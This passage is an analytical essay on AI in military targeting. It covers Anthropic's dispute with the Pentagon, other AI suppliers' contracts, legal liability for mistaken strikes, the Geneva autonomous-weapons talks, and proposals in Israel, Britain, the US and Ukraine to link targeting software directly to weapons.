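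The courts also gave different weight to the same incidents. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Lin found that in one such case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, which has more restrictions than the military version. The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. According to Lin, an Anthropic executive had questioned that use in a conversation with a software vendor, but nobody acted to stop it, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

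Lin's reading of these incidents is more detailed and more convincing, but the majority's broader point is harder to dismiss. Anthropic trains its models to follow principles that the company chooses, and a customer can't fully predict what a model will refuse. That would also be true of a model from a supplier with no contractual limits.

The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while other agencies can still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive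 rulings since 2018.

Suppliers that expect the same treatment as Anthropic could lose more by refusing than the value of the contract in dispute. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

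### What other companies accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists a ban on directing autonomous weapons among the company's "red lines". The published contract is weaker, because it allows all lawful purposes and rules out independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The prohibition would therefore no longer apply if policy stopped requiring human control.

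OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published language and Supreme Court precedent that this appears to be wrong. The wording supports them, because the clause on human control has no date. The contract cites the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive, but in a separate sentence about testing.

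OpenAI also relies on technical protections. It runs its models only in the cloud, keeps its own safety software in place and involves security-cleared staff. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. That may be true of a drone that has lost its radio connection, but software in a data centre could send targets over a direct link to a weapon elsewhere. OpenAI's staff and monitoring software might notice such a use, but running the model in the cloud would not prevent it.

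Google and Amazon accepted tighter limits on their ability to withhold service in Israel. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Project Nimbus, their 2021 cloud contract with the Israeli government, forbids them to cut off or restrict the government's access, even if its use breaches their ordinary terms of service.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had kept the power to withdraw its services, and on 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and that officers had used them to prepare air strikes. Microsoft had said in May that a review had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people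 in Gaza, but it opened a second review after the report. Smith said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report.

Microsoft did change its conduct, and publicity plainly caused the change, since the first review had led to no such step. Employees had also protested for months. But Smith based the decision on Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance of civilians, so the company never had to judge whether any strike was wrong. Its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity, continued.

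The effect on targeting was probably small. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the August report, and the newspaper's sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon. Moving that much data is inconvenient, and a force that fears another withdrawal may spend more on its own storage, but neither gives an analyst a reason to spend longer reviewing each name.

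### What international courts can reach

South Africa brought a case against Israel at the International Court of Justice in December 2023, accusing it of genocide in Gaza. The court hears disputes between states, so it cannot try an officer or a software company. Its jurisdiction in this case comes from the Genocide Convention, so it cannot rule on a strike that broke only the rules on distinction or proportionality. South Africa has to prove that Israel intended to destroy a group, in whole or in part. The court infers intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. Its 2024 orders against Israel were provisional and did not decide whether genocide had taken place.

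Evidence about Lavender could help either side in South Africa's genocide case against Israel. If South Africa could prove there was a standing permission to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, this would suggest that commanders accepted civilian deaths on a large scale. But Israel could argue that a force intent on destroying a population would not need software to pick out militants. A 20-second check is evidence of indifference to error, which is different from genocidal intent.

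The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, can act on crimes in Gaza because Palestine is a member, although Israel is not. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The warrants mainly concern the denial of food, water and medicine. The judges also found reasonable grounds to hold the two men responsible, as superiors, for attacks on civilians, but said the material before them supported findings on only two incidents. Proving that a particular strike was a crime takes evidence about its target and the people who approved it, most of which the attacking force holds.

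The court would have more difficulty taking up the Minab case. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court, so it could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case. The UN mission that found reasonable grounds to suspect war crimes cannot prosecute anyone.

### Why liability is hard to assign

A prosecutor with every record of a strike on a school might still be unable to convict anyone if a database listed the school as a barracks and the officer who approved the strike believed it. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a person normally commits a crime only with intent and knowledge, and an honest mistake of fact is a defence if it removes that intent. Military commanders face a stricter standard because they can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes they should have known about. But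 this standard applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and there may be no crime if everyone below the commander was merely careless.

The engineers who built the software did not know about the strike, and the company can say, as Palantir has, that the government was responsible for the data. Each person contributed a little and had some reason to rely on someone else's work.

The person who sets a threshold may be more exposed to prosecution. An officer who lets others bomb from a list with a known 10 per cent error rate can be almost certain that some names are wrong, even though he doesn't know which. If errors are independent, the chance that 100 such strikes include no mistaken target is about 1 in 38,000. The Rome Statute's definition of intent includes awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and a prosecutor could argue that the officer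 had that awareness. No court has settled whether such statistical knowledge amounts to intent to attack civilians. The defence would reply that the officer meant every strike to hit a militant, and that all targeting has some rate of error.

Past US cases give little sign that domestic courts will impose liability for mistaken attacks. After a US aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 personnel but charged none with a crime, because its inquiry found the attack was unintentional. Civil claims have also failed. Relatives of passengers on the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down sued the US government and the companies that built the Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*, holding that the law bars suits over combat.

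In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million as part of a settlement with Iran, which had sued it at the International Court of Justice. A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces whether or not any one person was at fault, so a claim between states avoids most of the difficulty of assigning fault when software is involved. Such a claim needs a court with jurisdiction, however, and this settlement came eight years after the shootdown.

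### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the experts' draft text was good enough to start negotiations. Campaigners kept up the pressure, and about 200 groups issued an appeal in 2026. In October, 163 states voted for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

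Early on 21 November 2026, members at the convention's review conference agreed only that a group of experts would develop an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia had obstructed stricter limits and the United States had not supported binding rules. More than 100 states wanted a new treaty, but the convention decides by consensus, so a few states were able to block it.

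Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The campaign Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate sets out no clear path to a binding agreement. These assessments can all be right, because the experts may now draft the instrument itself, but any member can still block the outcome.

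Decision-support systems are outside these talks as long as a person approves the target. The 2025 draft described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. That would cover targeting software linked directly to a weapon, because the two count as one system, but not Lavender or Maven as officials describe them. A treaty on these lines would discourage forces from removing the human approver but not from approving targets in 20 seconds, so a force might keep the approver mainly to stay outside the rules.

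Some broader texts do cover decision support. The best known is a 2023 US-led political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It is not binding and provides no way to check whether states comply.

### Conduct, wording and secrecy

Publicity affects what institutions write. Three days after its deal with the Pentagon, OpenAI announced new contract language that ruled out deliberate surveillance of Americans much more plainly, but it announced no change to the clause on autonomous weapons. The new wording protects American voters and customers, while the people at risk from a badly chosen target mostly live outside the United States.

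The threat of prosecution has also encouraged concealment. In January 2025 a Brazilian judge ordered police to investigate an Israeli reservist on holiday there, after a pro-Palestinian group filed a complaint based partly on his social media posts. He left the country, and within days the Israeli military restricted news media from showing the names and faces of most serving combat soldiers. The documented response to the case was therefore to make soldiers harder to identify, though it may also have made some of them more careful in Gaza. The Pentagon's decision to hold back its report on Minab until after the midterm elections has a similar effect, whatever its reason.

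Secrecy can cancel out a heavier penalty for wrong strikes. Suppose a wrong strike brings a penalty of 10*V* if it becomes known, where *V* is the value of a valid strike, and the chance of exposure is 20 per cent. The expected penalty is 2*V*. If campaigners double the penalty and the force halves the chance of exposure, the expected penalty stays at 2*V*, and the force has no more reason to check its targets than before.

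The controversy has not put off buyers. On 27 November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal for Maven worth about $300 million, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Poland's defence minister said no European company could offer the same capabilities. He promised that Poland would keep the servers and the data, which addresses concern about depending on an American supplier but does nothing to prevent wrong strikes.

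Outside pressure has probably changed targeting itself in at least one case. Israeli officers told Abraham that the military stopped bombing junior militants in their homes partly because of American pressure. Israel could not easily replace the United States, which supplied many of its bombs. By contrast, Unit 8200 could find another company to store its recordings, and the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude.

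## Proposals in 2025 and 2026 to link target generation to weapons, and what has held them back

Lavender, Habsora and Maven all rely on a person to pass the target on to a weapon. Removing that step can require little technical change. A Maven user already picks the target, the aircraft and the time of the strike in one program, so a direct link might need little more than permission to send the target without the user's click.

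British and American officials have openly discussed removing that step in some circumstances. The public evidence about Israel is vaguer. Ukraine and Russia have started with the weapon instead, building target recognition into it.

### Israel's wider autonomy

The best-known claim about Israel comes from a European general quoted in The Economist in March 2026, who said that Israel had given decision-support systems more autonomy "to generate targets" than the general would ever have received. Hvylya, which relays the story, treats this as a comparison with American commanders, but in the quotation the general compares Israel only with their own experience.

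This is a single anonymous remark about producing targets. There seems to be no well-sourced public account of Israeli officers asking to connect Lavender or Habsora to a drone, or of a superior refusing them. Sharma, in the Journal of Defence Studies, describes Lavender as a real-world version of the human-machine partnership in Yossi Sariel's book, but Lavender's output still went to an officer.

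Israel has shortened other steps, however. Its planners brought a target bank of thousands of Iranian sites to the joint preparations for the 2026 war, each already matched with suitable munitions. That left mostly approval and timing to settle.

Server in the Sky, a system that runs on a computer aboard Israeli drones, comes closer to a direct link. Benjakob (2026) describes it from internal military documents in *Comment les drones israéliens génèrent des cibles au-dessus de Gaza*, a French version of a Haaretz report. The system analyses the drone's camera and sensor data, detects and classifies targets, and decides whether to keep tracking them or pass them on. It also divides the work among several drones, so that one can take over when cloud blocks another's view.

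The fleet includes strike drones as well as surveillance drones. An armed drone with this computer carries both the software and the weapon, so linking them directly would need little new hardware. But according to the documents, the server sends its targets to staff at a command centre, pilots or troops on the ground, who can reject them.

The Hebrew news site Kikar also reports that the military combined the server with another system, Spectro, to find and intercept hostile drones from Syria and Lebanon. It is unclear who approves those interceptions. A hostile drone has nobody on board and may be out of reach in minutes, so approval would be easier to drop for these interceptions than for any of the fleet's other tasks.

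The IDF's stated procedure rules out a direct link for other strikes. It says that operational commanders, and "certainly not technological tools", approve strikes. It also forbids strikes by category without an individual assessment of each one. The rule on categories is the greater obstacle, because a direct link requires deciding in advance which outputs the weapon may act on, such as every launcher that the software rates above 90 per cent, and that amounts to approval by category.

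In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, an anonymous military source listed five stages in a strike: intelligence, planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation, and a further assessment if new information arrives. Linking the intelligence software directly to weapons would skip the last four. The source was describing how the process should work, and the officers who spoke to Abraham described much less scrutiny.

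There may also be little demand for a direct link. Removing a 20-second check would save almost no time in an attack on a man asleep at home, and the military would lose its main answer to critics, which is that a person made the decision.

In September 2026, meanwhile, Israel's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, announced a branch that will develop robotic systems able to carry out missions independently, according to *IDF launches new unit dedicated to AI, unmanned systems* (World Israel News, 2026). *Israeli military establishing new unmanned systems and AI arm* (Amiton, 2026) reports that the branch will rank alongside the air, land and naval arms. Zamir justified the branch by warning that Israel could no longer count on a technological lead over its enemies. A drone can fly a whole mission by itself and still wait for a person to approve its target, so neither announcement is a decision on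 linking target generation directly to weapons.

### Britain's review

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" when AI-enabled weapons identify, select and attack targets. According to *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, an article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, the Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026 because it considered them out of date.

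The Financial Times reported in May that some unnamed officials wanted human involvement to be optional. The armed forces minister, Al Carns, spoke to the newspaper on the record. The blog post *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026) quotes him as saying that there must be a human in the loop, but that forces need "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required" because adversaries would not care about having one. According to the Greek news site in.gr, Carns also said that his view was consistent with government policy, and that some British missile systems can already find and engage targets with limited human intervention.

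He may be right about the policy. The wording sets no minimum level of human involvement, so a lawyer could argue that switching on a warship's defences is the appropriate involvement during a missile attack. Drone Wars' *Killing By Code* calls the phrase "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is a little harsh, since the phrase covers identifying and selecting targets as well as attacking them, but it would be hard to prove that anyone had broken the rule.

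In Britain, the question of whether to link target generation to weapons is most practical in Project Asgard, which connects sensors, AI software and weapons so that the Army can find and strike targets faster. The Ministry of Defence showed journalists a mock headquarters using it in July 2025. According to press reports, Asgard could technically run without human approval. That would remove the step in which an officer accepts the software's proposal.

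A system's technical abilities are weak evidence of how armed forces plan to use it, because they own many systems with modes they do not use. But the US Army turned to the Patriot missile system's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War after years of telling crews not to use it. A mode that already exists can come into use within days, without the years of development that might give critics time to object.

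Also in July 2025, the ministry invited companies to develop AI software for the "Decide" element of the Army's targeting cycle, and has since given 26 of them contracts. Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting decisions would erode human oversight and "inevitably mean more civilian casualties". Software for this step could also slow a bad decision, for instance by showing an officer that two sources disagree. Whether it does will depend largely on whether the Army asks its suppliers for such checks or only for speed.

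The larger project is the Digital Targeting Web, a set of connected systems to join the forces' sensors, headquarters and weapons. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, says its first elements were due in 2026. A new centre for uncrewed systems in Swindon will support it, according to Drone Wars' *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*. The network does not link target generation directly to weapons as long as people approve the targets that pass through it, but it makes such a link easier to introduce later, since the force would only have to change a rule and some settings.

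Britain has since changed government, and Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government has "doubled down" on its military AI ambitions. Overton (2026) criticised the plans in November in *Autonomous military targeting*, partly because the ministry fails to record civilian harm. Without those records, officials could not show that software makes fewer mistakes than officers do.

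On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He was warning about AI that improves itself without human direction, not about targeting, but the principle makes it awkward for ministers to endorse strikes that nobody approves. Even so, a commander who limits a weapon to one area for one hour, with a stop button, could claim to be in control without approving each target. The obstacles in Britain so far look more political than technical.

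### The American doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which it has not published but Bloomberg has reviewed. According to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, The Straits Times' reprint of Bloomberg's report, the doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current practice, and it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

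This is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. Another sentence contains the stronger claim that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

A Joint Staff spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the changes were "significant" and included the new chapter on AI, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The spokesperson also said the update took several years, so it was probably not a response to the war with Iran.

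Both sentences come from a chapter about the future, and neither authorises anything. Bloomberg called the document the most explicit sign yet that the Pentagon is focused on removing humans from life-and-death decisions. The quoted lines support the weaker claim that Pentagon planners expect to remove humans from these decisions in some operations and want commanders to get used to the idea.

The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It says that AI-enhanced decisions raise serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not provide them. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting says that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking", and holds commanders responsible for complying with the law of war whatever tool they use.

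The doctrine expects AI to confirm information by comparing target data from several platforms. This proposed benefit is doubtful after the school strike in Minab, because the comparison would not help if all the platforms relied on the same outdated database entry.

#### The 90-day revision

In June President Trump ordered the military and the security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive matters more than the doctrine because it determines which weapons need a senior review. It is unclear whether or how the revision changed the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

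Changing a definition could have as much effect as changing a principle. Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that the definitions needed an update, when people disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was. Targeting software linked directly to a missile forms an autonomous weapon, but neither part is one if officials review them separately. A definition that covered the combination would bring a direct link under senior review without banning it.

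On 25 June, after the memorandum, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to turn intelligence into options for commanders more quickly, and said the network would not select or strike targets by itself. An official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Under that wording, a force could still decide that some strikes are routine rather than critical and do not need a human in the loop.

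In September, US and Russian lawyers in Geneva together weakened a draft provision that would have required people to review AI-generated targets before a strike, according to Kenneth Roth's opinion article *AI weapons systems are already here*. Roth is a long-standing critic of such weapons. If he is right, the US government does not want an international text that would oblige people to approve targets in the future, which is compatible with the Pentagon's statement that people approve them now.

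No American official appears to have publicly refused to link target generation directly to weapons. A lack of guidelines, required reviews and caution among officers have delayed such a link. A senior special operations officer said that troops must be careful that AI delivers violence "only where we intend", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

### Ukraine and the jammed signal

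In Ukraine, the pressure for autonomy comes mainly from jamming. A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio, using the video it sends back. As the drone descends towards its target, trees or buildings can block the signal, and enemy transmitters can drown it out. The pilot then loses contact with the drone in the last seconds, when steering matters most.

*Terminal guidance* keeps a drone following the vehicle its pilot selected on the screen, even if the signal is lost. Suppose pilots start 100 attacks and jamming cuts the signal near the end of 60. Without guidance, at most 40 drones can hit. If guidance works three times out of four, another 45 can. A person has chosen the target in every case, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon as defined here, even when nobody is controlling it at the moment of impact.

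The next step is a drone that searches for targets itself. According to TecnoAndroid, Ukraine's Saker Scout uses computer vision to search for preset types of military target and can attack them without human confirmation. Russia reportedly has Lancet drones with similar functions, but in.gr notes that it is unclear how much humans are involved in the final decision. These drones are useful where jamming is so heavy that a pilot would never see the target.

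As an alternative to autonomy, both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which no transmitter can jam. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it keeps a person in the loop.

In May 2026 a Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake, possibly because Russian jamming confused its autonomous systems. In July a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*. In an October interview with LB.ua, a Ukrainian specialist described a drone that was probably from the same attack. It carried a small Nvidia computer loaded with images of the terrain and a list of the target types it had been trained to recognise and attack. Experts concluded that the drone had made the decision to strike autonomously. It is unclear whether it misidentified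 the petrol station or worked as its makers intended.

The same specialist said that Ukraine still believes a person should make the final decision, but that nobody can now stop the technology because Russia will develop it regardless. He compared autonomy to the Manhattan Project. He also said that Russia's use of AI in weapons could hardly be called widespread so far. His claim that full autonomy is inevitable is therefore a forecast, made by someone with good reason to fear that Russia will develop it first.

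Ukraine's experience with drones is a poor argument for linking Maven or Asgard directly to a weapon. Those drones select targets autonomously because jamming cuts them off from their pilots. A direct link needs a working connection between the targeting software and the weapon, and a force that has one can usually send the target to an officer too. The officer may still be too slow, but the case for a direct link would then rest on staffing and speed rather than jamming.

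Speed does not clearly require a direct link between target generation and weapons either. Ukraine's DELTA system, which helps units plan and direct their fire, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, according to Ukrainian government figures that POST cites. That is twice the number of targets US forces struck on the first day in Iran. Ukraine presumably manages this because many crews each decide on a few strikes, whereas a central headquarters has to approve a long list.

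### Whether a commander can verify targets in advance

The main legal obstacle is the duty under Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify a target. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, argued in 2026 that an attacker cannot fully meet this duty when activating an autonomous weapon. If that is right, an officer who links target generation directly to weapons in the morning has not verified the targets those weapons will strike in the afternoon.

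Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, points out that after a weapon is activated, a combatant may surrender or be wounded, civilians may enter the area, and the weapon may encounter a situation nobody foresaw. These risks grow with the delay between activation and strike. If, for example, there is a 2 per cent chance in any hour that civilians move into a target area, the risk that they have arrived is about 0.03 per cent one minute after activation and 38 per cent after 24 hours.

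But accepted weapons also involve a delay between verification and impact. A cruise missile may fly for an hour towards a building that nobody is watching, and few lawyers would call the attack unlawful for that reason alone. If the duty to verify required a person to watch the target until impact, it would rule out much ordinary artillery fire.

The argument holds despite this objection because the two officers know different things beforehand. An officer who launches a cruise missile has a particular building in mind and can examine the evidence about it, while an officer who opens a direct link knows only a description, such as "rocket launchers in this district with a score above 90 per cent". The second officer can check how well the software performed in tests, but this verifies a method, whereas Article 57 requires verifying the objectives.

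A second objection is that the law requires only what is "feasible", so an attacker may not have to make a later check if jamming prevents it. This objection is stronger for a Ukrainian drone crew than for a headquarters with good communications. Even the drone crew has to consider Article 57's rule on the choice of weapons, since it could have chosen a weapon that would not lose contact, or attacked somewhere with fewer civilians.

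Software may also be able to verify the target. A drone that images a launcher two seconds before impact provides more recent information than any officer had an hour earlier, and Article 57 does not say that a human must do the verifying. The duty to cancel an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military is harder to meet, because when nobody is watching, only what the software can recognise can become apparent. It might detect that a truck has left, but it is much less likely to identify a man waving a shirt as surrendering.

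Sari's argument is therefore strong against a link that stays open for hours over a town, and against any link that selects people. But it is weak against a defence that shoots at incoming missiles, because a missile's status cannot change in the few seconds before interception. A force could also limit the activation, for example to one type of launcher in one square kilometre for ten minutes. The officer could then examine nearly everything the weapon might hit, and opening the link would start to resemble approving a particular target.

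### Which obstacles would last

Verification is one of six recurring obstacles. Supplier refusals and the treaty talks add to them, but a force can change suppliers, and the talks have produced no binding rule. The table gives a judgement of how much each obstacle would weaken with better technology or a more intense war.

| Obstacle | Effect of better technology | Effect of a more intense war |
| --- | --- | --- |
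| Duty to verify each target | Eases it for military equipment, much less for people | Eases it in practice, as less is feasible |
| Commanders' liability | Little, and good records may increase it | Eases it if superiors authorise the link |
| Unreliable identification | Removes much of it for equipment in open areas | Makes errors more common, but forces tolerate more of them |
| Stale data | Removes much of it | Makes it worse |
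| Allies' rules | Little | Eases them if the allies are fighting too |
| Public reaction | Some, if forces publish error rates | Eases it until a serious mistake becomes known |

#### Identification

Software will probably become very good at recognising tanks by their shape and air-defence radars by their signals. Whether that is good enough to link it directly to weapons depends on what else is nearby. Suppose a program recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. On a stretch of front with 50 tanks and 500 civilian vehicles, it will flag about 48 tanks and, on average, half a civilian vehicle. In a region with as many tanks but 200,000 civilian vehicles, it will flag about 200 civilian vehicles. A force might reasonably allow a direct link on the front line and forbid it a few kilometres behind.

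People are harder to identify as lawful targets, because membership of an armed group is not visible. A fighter in a T-shirt can look like his civilian neighbour, and Lavender could infer membership only from indirect signs. Wounds and surrender also change a person's legal protection within seconds. No likely improvement in sensors would remove this obstacle, although a force under pressure could decide to ignore it, as the Israeli military did when it accepted an error rate of about 10 per cent.

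An enemy will also adapt to better target recognition. Once a force lets software fire at anything that looks like a launcher, its opponent has a reason to build cheap imitation launchers, and perhaps to put them where a mistaken strike would cause outrage. Decoys may fool people too, but each person decides separately and can learn from earlier decisions, while a program may make the same mistake with every copy of a decoy until somebody updates it.

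#### Stale data

Outdated records are the obstacle that technology could reduce most, as the automatic checks proposed after the Minab strike suggest. According to The Straits Times, targeting experts hope for an automated comparison with public maps that would flag anomalies for a person to review. A force that combined such a check with a direct link from target generation to weapons would have to either drop each flagged target or send it to an officer. If it sent flagged targets to an officer, the link would be direct only for the targets that the check did not flag.

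The source of the target also matters. A link from a database to a missile would pass on an outdated label, as the staff did with the school in Minab. A drone that recognises a launcher with its own camera uses current images. This is no advantage with buildings, because a clinic in a former barracks may still look like a barracks from above.

A long war makes the problem worse. As families shelter in factories and headquarters move into schools, records that were accurate in the first week become misleading by the tenth. Analysts would have to update them more often when they had the least time.

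#### Liability

The new American doctrine keeps commanders responsible for what their tools do. That gives them a reason to avoid linking target generation directly to weapons, since they would be responsible for strikes on targets that nobody on their staff had seen. Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar quoted by TecnoAndroid, expects less human involvement to put significant pressure on the legal frameworks for accountability, predictability and the protection of civilians.

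Better software would not change who is responsible. It might even increase the risk for commanders, because a good system logs the threshold they set, the error rate they knew of and the warnings they overrode.

Superiors could reduce the risk much more easily than engineers could. If a minister or a theatre commander authorised the link in writing and fixed its limits, the officer who switched it on could say he had followed lawful orders. Prosecutions for mistaken strikes are rare in any case. If a country feared losing a war, its officers would probably worry more about being too slow than about an inquiry years later.

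#### Allies

Allied forces often share intelligence, so one country's information may be used in another's strike. A government that requires human approval for strikes might refuse to send data to an ally whose software can fire without such approval. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* recommends that allies align their targeting policies and procedures, partly to reduce such friction and avoid striking the same target twice.

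This can hold back a coalition, since the strictest member may insist on its own rules as a condition of taking part. It is also a moral issue for governments that present themselves as more lawful than their enemies. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that the Western alliance has drawn its strength for eighty years from moral legitimacy and shared values.

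Alignment among allies can loosen rules as well as tighten them. Semafor reports that other NATO members are also debating whether to relax their limits. If the United States adopted systems in which AI initiates action and Britain made human involvement optional, a smaller ally that wanted to keep requiring human approval might no longer have time for it on the shared network.

#### Public reaction

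In a spring 2026 poll by the campaign group Public Citizen, three quarters of respondents said AI was not reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions, and 21 per cent of Americans supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. The figures appear in a campaigner's article in The Progressive, *End the Use of AI in Warfare* (2026). Public Citizen has its own position on the subject, so the wording of the questions may have influenced the answers, although the majority is large.

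Some of this opposition might fade if forces published error rates for their targeting software and the rates were low, but none has published them. Opposition would probably fade faster in a country under attack. Few people object to a machine that shoots down a missile heading for their city, so a government could first link targeting software directly to weapons for that purpose and later extend the link to strikes on the launchers.

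One mistaken strike could revive objections about reliability, as happened with Patriot in 2003, but Patriot had killed the coalition's own airmen. If a direct link between target generation and weapons killed a family in an enemy town by mistake, nobody in the attacking force would count the deaths unless journalists or investigators reached the site.
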